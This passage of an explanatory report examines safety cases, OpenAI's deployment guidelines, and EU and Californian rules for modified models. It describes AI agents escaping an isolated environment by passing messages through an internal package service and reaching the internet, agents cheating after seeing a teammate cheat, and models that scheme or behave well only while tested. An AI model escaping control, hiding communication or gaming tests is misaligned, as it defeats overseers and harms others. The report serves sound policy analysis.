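| External deployment | With the public | More alignment and safety tests; for the most capable models, outside testing as well |

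Some tests before internal deployment check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and measure how the new model behaves. Replayed work resembles real use more closely than an invented dilemma does, so the model should have fewer clues that it is being tested. Before release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts the model set off during internal use.

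日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The company's Safety Advisory Group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The organisation therefore makes the final judgement itself, although outsiders now contribute some of the evidence.

### Tests, argument and no formal bound

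Most of the evidence in such a case comes from tests. Teams try to break the isolation, plant misbehaviour for the monitor to find, and watch the model in realistic work. Whether the results show that a run is acceptably safe is a matter of argument and judgement. Neither 卜's account of the September guidelines nor 日本時事新聞's account of the November document mentions a formal bound on harm or a limit on KL divergence.

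A KL limit would fit these cases poorly. Reinforcement learning at this scale is meant to give the model abilities its base lacks, and nobody has shown that the base is safe when it has tools and works for days. A formal bound could help more with containment, because engineers can specify what a program inside the isolated environment must never be able to reach.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument was the easiest to support with tests, but it stops holding as models improve. After July, OpenAI could hardly argue that its models were unable to break into other companies' systems.

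OpenAI now relies on control while a model is in research. According to 日本時事新聞, the company believes that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. At release, it relies more on the model's trustworthiness, because a model that millions of people use can no longer be isolated. OpenAI therefore relies more on the argument that is harder to test at the stage with the most exposure.

Anthropic has published reports with a similar purpose. In a pilot report of October 2025, it assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work, and judged the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. It based this judgement on tests of the model's behaviour, limits on its abilities and monitoring inside the company, and it too gave no formal bound. An internal team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report. The model had been on sale for months by then, so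 the report could inform later decisions but not that release. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier in the process, but the company must publish only the findings of incident investigations and the improvements that follow.

### Who must prove what

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (*Science*, 2024), takes the strictest position on the burden of proof. It concerns agents that plan over long periods to obtain reward, and that might secure it best by escaping human control. Testing a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is either dangerous or uninformative, because the agent may escape if the test gives it a real chance, or behave well until the test is over if it recognises that it is being tested. Cohen and his colleagues therefore hold that developers should not build such agents without assurance that they are safe, and that passing tests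 does not provide that assurance.

The July incident supports the first half of that dilemma, since the model escaped during a test. It supports the second half less directly, because people noticed, investigated and changed their defences. They learned something from the test, though it harmed another company.

Advocates of safety cases also put the burden on the developer, but they accept a wider range of evidence. A safety case may combine tests, control measures and theory, and the developer may proceed if competent reviewers find it convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, support outside reviewers, and consider using the cases to judge compliance with future rules. Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI, discussed in the last section, would demand a quantitative guarantee once the risk passes some threshold.

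Others would let a developer release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Delay keeps a useful product from people and may let a less careful rival move ahead. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm, so a strict demand for proof could block every release. But the people who would have to show the danger often lack access to the model, its training data and the company's internal alerts. In April 2025 even OpenAI's own testers could not meet that burden.

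### When weak evidence justifies refusal

The disagreement depends partly on the size of the possible loss. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, L the loss if the model turns out to be dangerous, and p the probability that it is. Refusing release is the better choice when

p · L > B, or p > B / L

Suppose the release is worth $10 billion. If a failure would cost $100 billion, refusal makes sense only when the probability of failure, p, exceeds 10%. If a failure would cost $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

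Now add some weak evidence. Suppose that 1% of models like this one are dangerous, that 95% of safe models pass the developer's tests, and that half of the dangerous ones pass too. After a pass, the probability of danger is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.53%

With p at 1%, the developer should release the model if failure would cost $100 billion, but not if it would cost $10 trillion. To justify release in the $10 trillion case, the tests would have to catch about 91% of dangerous models. If dangerous models recognise the tests and pass as often as safe ones, p stays at 1% however many tests the developer runs. A small KL divergence lowers p only if dangerous models usually have a larger one, and the earlier examples include harmful and harmless changes with the same KL divergence.

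A developer can also delay release to improve its tests. Suppose that three more months of work would cost $1 billion in lost benefits and produce a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models that passed the first time. Ignoring false alarms, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.53% × 90% × L, which exceeds $1 billion once L is above about $210 billion. Outright refusal beats immediate release only once L is above about $1.9 trillion. Between those figures, immediate release is better than refusal, but waiting is better than either. Waiting is not worthwhile if the three months produce no better test.

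The result also depends on who does the calculation. A company that earns $2 billion from the release and cannot lose more than its own value, say $200 billion, would accept any risk below 1%. It would release the model at a risk of 0.53% even if the loss to everyone were $10 trillion. This is a reason to let someone other than the developer judge the evidence, whatever standard that person applies.

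Supporters of faster release can also change the answer. If refusing would raise the chance of an equally costly failure at a rival company by half a percentage point, refusal would lower the total risk by only 0.03 points, less than the 0.1 points needed to justify it when L is $10 trillion. But the half-point increase is also a claim about danger, and no test of the developer's own model can support it.

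For an ordinary chat model, the expected benefits of release often clearly outweigh the expected loss. If the chance of a $10 trillion failure is one in a billion, for example, the expected loss from it is $10,000. Demanding stronger evidence makes most sense for models that could plausibly do great damage, but their probability of failure is also the hardest to estimate.

### Westover's objection

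In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) wants AI development to slow down but opposes using safety cases to decide when. The scheme Westover criticises would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape control, and to halt development until it has answered their concerns.

The first complaint holds even if the auditors are never wrong. A company that builds a nearly dangerous model and then stops still has a model worth stealing, and Westover considers current security too weak to prevent theft. Rivals and foreign governments would also find a promise to stop later hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

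Westover's second complaint is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis, while companies pressed them hard for approval. Westover expects this to lead to "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as before but with official approval.

Uncertainty about hidden motives makes a compelling case hard to make. A researcher may think it 80% likely that a model is not scheming against its overseers, but may still be unable to confirm this when it is true. If a scheming model and an honest one behave alike in every available test, the researcher remains 80% confident whichever model is being tested, which is far from enough when the threshold is 0.1%.

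OpenAI's guidelines partly address the first complaint, because they apply before a training run as well as before release. They do little about stolen research, since the containment they describe is mainly meant to keep the model from escaping. They are weaker on the second complaint than the scheme Westover attacks, because OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes, while outside auditors may inspect the case but, on 卜's account, cannot block the run.

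The best reply to the second complaint is that the rule gives the right result if no compelling case exists, because honest reviewers will refuse and development will stop. Westover is in effect predicting that reviewers will not be honest or firm enough. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI held back its largest run in August, accepted costly delays, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. But in April 2025, with much less at stake, it overrode its testers because users liked the product.

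Safety cases may also be useful before anyone can complete one. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Working on them drew Clymer's attention to faults too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. However, the same discussion warns that people whose job is to argue for safety may start to reason towards the answer they want.

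Westover's own proposals are stopgap rules that an inspector could check without deciding whether a model is safe. Governments could forbid companies to use any model for AI research until six months after they made it, or cap the computing power they spend on such research. Neither rule includes a criterion for lifting it, so Westover also wants a science of risk assessment to provide one. A government could impose such a limit now and accept safety cases as grounds for relaxing it later, which would leave the burden of proof on the developer and make inaction the safe default. Westover acknowledges that pausing for too long has dangers too, such as an adversary building powerful AI first, but believes that the United States has a lead of several months over China.

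### Long's objection

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that engineers can apply their methods to advanced AI at all. Long, a doctoral student among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, starts from how they normally work. They first draw a system boundary between the parts the designer is responsible for and the environment. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody is responsible for some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to address risks that no designer can control.

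Engineers then state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. A self-driving car's safety case, for example, might cover dry motorways in daylight. Engineers usually consider harm from intended use rather than deliberate attack. Long argues that applying these ideas to a highly capable AI system quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems that researchers also study in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

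The July incident shows why it is hard to draw a boundary around a system. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they wrote files to an internal service for software packages, used it to leave each other messages, and reached the internet through it. An engineer drawing the boundary in June might reasonably have placed that service outside the system, but the agents made it part of the system by using it this way.

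A design domain is no easier to specify. A general-purpose agent works wherever its users send it and changes the conditions it operates in. In Vaid's experiments, agents began to cheat after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating, so those conditions also include the behavior of other agents. Intended use is also harder to distinguish from attack, because the agent may look for a way around the safeguards even when its user asks for nothing improper.

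One reply is to choose systems for which the old concepts still work. A training run in an isolated cluster has a clearer boundary than a public assistant with access to email and code, and a form that can display only approved doses has an even clearer one. A developer could start with the narrowest use, where the safety case is strongest, and allow wider use as evidence accumulates. Narrow systems lack much of what makes general-purpose agents valuable, so companies will be reluctant to limit themselves to them for long.

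Engineers could also answer that they have always built things before the underlying concepts were finished. Bridge builders improved their theory after many bridges had fallen, and OpenAI redrew its own boundaries after July. Learning from failure is reasonable when people can investigate and repair the failure, as they could at Hugging Face. But it gives no assurance about a first failure too large to recover from, and a safety case for the most capable models has to address that failure before it happens.

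## European and Californian rules on evidence for modified models

OpenAI wrote its own guidelines for safety cases and can change them. Developers also have legal duties in the European Union and California, and the rules in both places cover modified models. EU rules require developers of very capable models to justify a model's release to a regulator, partly relying, if they choose, on its similarity to an earlier, accepted model. California's rules mainly require disclosure.

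### Duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the classification but must provide the evidence against it. The developer can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, but not that its safeguards make it harmless.

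Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

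### What a developer must show before release

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Those who don't must show that they comply in some other way. Before releasing a model under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

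The developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report containing:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, whom the developer must normally involve.

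The evidence required under the Code is mostly empirical. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The Code mentions high-assurance quantitative guarantees only as an example of a possible safeguard, although Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, chaired one of the working groups that wrote it.

The developer makes the first judgement, using acceptance criteria it sets and justifies itself. It must normally give the AI Office its report by the time of release, but it does not need the Office's approval. The Commission can then demand information, test the model, require a recall and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission's testers to get the same access as the developer's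 employees, including to the weights. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market, but only if it has at least preliminary grounds for finding a breach of the Act.

The developer therefore has to produce the evidence, and the regulator has to act if it is poor. How well this works depends partly on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

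### Relying on evidence from an earlier model

When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. The developer can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the old justification has been materially undermined, for instance because further training has changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

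A developer who never tests for a new tendency may have no such grounds. For example, the Code mentions public mental health among the areas to consider, but in April 2025 OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have shown a change.

A developer can also skip some work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It has to show this separately for each systemic risk. The earlier model can serve as the reference if:

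- it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a Model Report at the AI Office;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which for another company's model can mean having everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

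The new model then qualifies if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
- its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference between the models could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

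The developer must justify the comparison in the Model Report and allow for measurement errors and missing information. It can then release the model without an outside evaluation of that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

### Closeness under the Code and closeness in KL

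Both this comparison and an argument from a small KL divergence start from an accepted model, but they measure closeness differently.

| | Argument from a small KL | "Similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted model | Any base model that the developer trusts | A fully assessed model, or one on the market before July 2025 |
| What the developer compares | Probabilities of outputs | Ways to cause harm, benchmark scores and known differences |
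| Changes that count | Improvements and deteriorations alike | Only those that may increase risk |
| Limit on the rate of harm | Only with a known base rate | None |

The Code's approach is better suited to safety than the KL argument in one respect, because it does not count fine-tuning against a model when that fine-tuning teaches it to refuse dangerous requests more often. Such fine-tuning increases the model's KL divergence from the base. The option of using an older model as the reference is weaker, because the developer may never have put that model through the full assessment. The KL argument has the same problem when nobody has shown that the base model is safe.

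Benchmark scores can also miss changes that KL would detect. After fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, a model may stop refusing harmful requests, which would raise its KL on those requests, but still answer the questions in a biology benchmark as well as before. The third condition covers lost safeguards, but only if the developer knows of the loss or has reason to suspect it. Since researchers have shown that even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a developer arguably has reason to test for this after any fine-tuning.

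Sampling error limits the comparison of scores too. If two models each answer about half of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 4.4 percentage points. Narrowing it to one point would take about 19,000 questions, too many for a lightweight evaluation.

Small increases could also add up over successive versions, as they do when a developer keeps resetting the reference model for a KL penalty. If ten updates each raise the score by two points, the final version scores 20 points above the original. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, but the Code doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation counts as having completed it. Comparing every version with the last one that outsiders evaluated would avoid the problem.

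### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible

In the European Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

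A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. Its documentation duties cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, but expects the number to grow.

The threshold measures the compute used to modify a model, not how much the model's behaviour changes. A very large modification will probably change a model significantly, but a small one can too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke Llama-2's refusals with ten examples and five updates to the weights. A small modification like this could meet the European Commission's general test, because it might significantly change the systemic risk. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes fine-tuners as becoming providers only above the one-third threshold. The guidelines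 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Responsibility can also depend on who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, the Commission may treat the developer as the modifier. The change would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer would remain responsible for assessing it.

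Regulators could instead measure the change directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. They also discuss compute and data as possible proxies for the change. Comparing individual answers is closer to what KL measures. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

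### Disclosure under SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use.

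Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

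The Act sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification. A large developer chooses its own test and must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The test could be a limit on KL divergence from the original model, but a model can stop refusing harmful requests even when that divergence is small.

SB 53 does not require any particular level of evidence. Developers need no approval before release, and the Act does not specify which tests they must run or how low the risk must be. A large developer could run weak tests and still comply if it described them truthfully and followed its own framework. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits and safety procedures before training, but ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that SB 53 leaves these out. Outsiders can still criticise the evidence a developer discloses,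 and a developer that breaks its published framework risks civil penalties.

### A model fine-tuned for medical advice

Suppose that a health company takes a model whose developer has completed the EU assessment, and fine-tunes it to give medical advice. The original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model has 200 billion parameters and the company trains it on 50 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning takes

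6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The EU threshold for this model is 10²⁶ operations, more than a million times what the company used. If the company did not know the original model's training compute, the substitute threshold would still be about 55,000 times the amount it used.

| Who fine-tunes the model | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The health company, on its own computers | No provider duties, by the compute threshold | No duties, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations to train a model |
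| The original developer | Updated assessment and Model Report before release, if the change materially undermines the old justification | Transparency report, if the version counts as substantially modified |

If the original developer made the medical version, it might want to use the earlier model as a safe reference. Medical training could raise scores on biology benchmarks, so the medical version might fail the comparison for biological weapons but pass it for cyberattacks. The developer would then need an outside evaluation only for the biological risk. Neither comparison would show whether the medical version recommends safe doses.

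Other EU rules cover the medical product itself. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that since August 2026, companies have had to ensure that chatbots tell users they are talking to an AI. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company can also take on new duties when it repurposes a system for a high-risk area. A product that the health company intends for diagnosis or treatment will usually count as a medical device. EU device law already requires clinical evidence for such products, and often a check by an outside body.

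The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices apply only from 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit those requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

California's SB 53 would not require either company to provide evidence about the quality of the medical advice. Its definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Wrong doses that harmed many patients in separate conversations might therefore fall outside this definition, though other laws on medical products and negligence could still apply.
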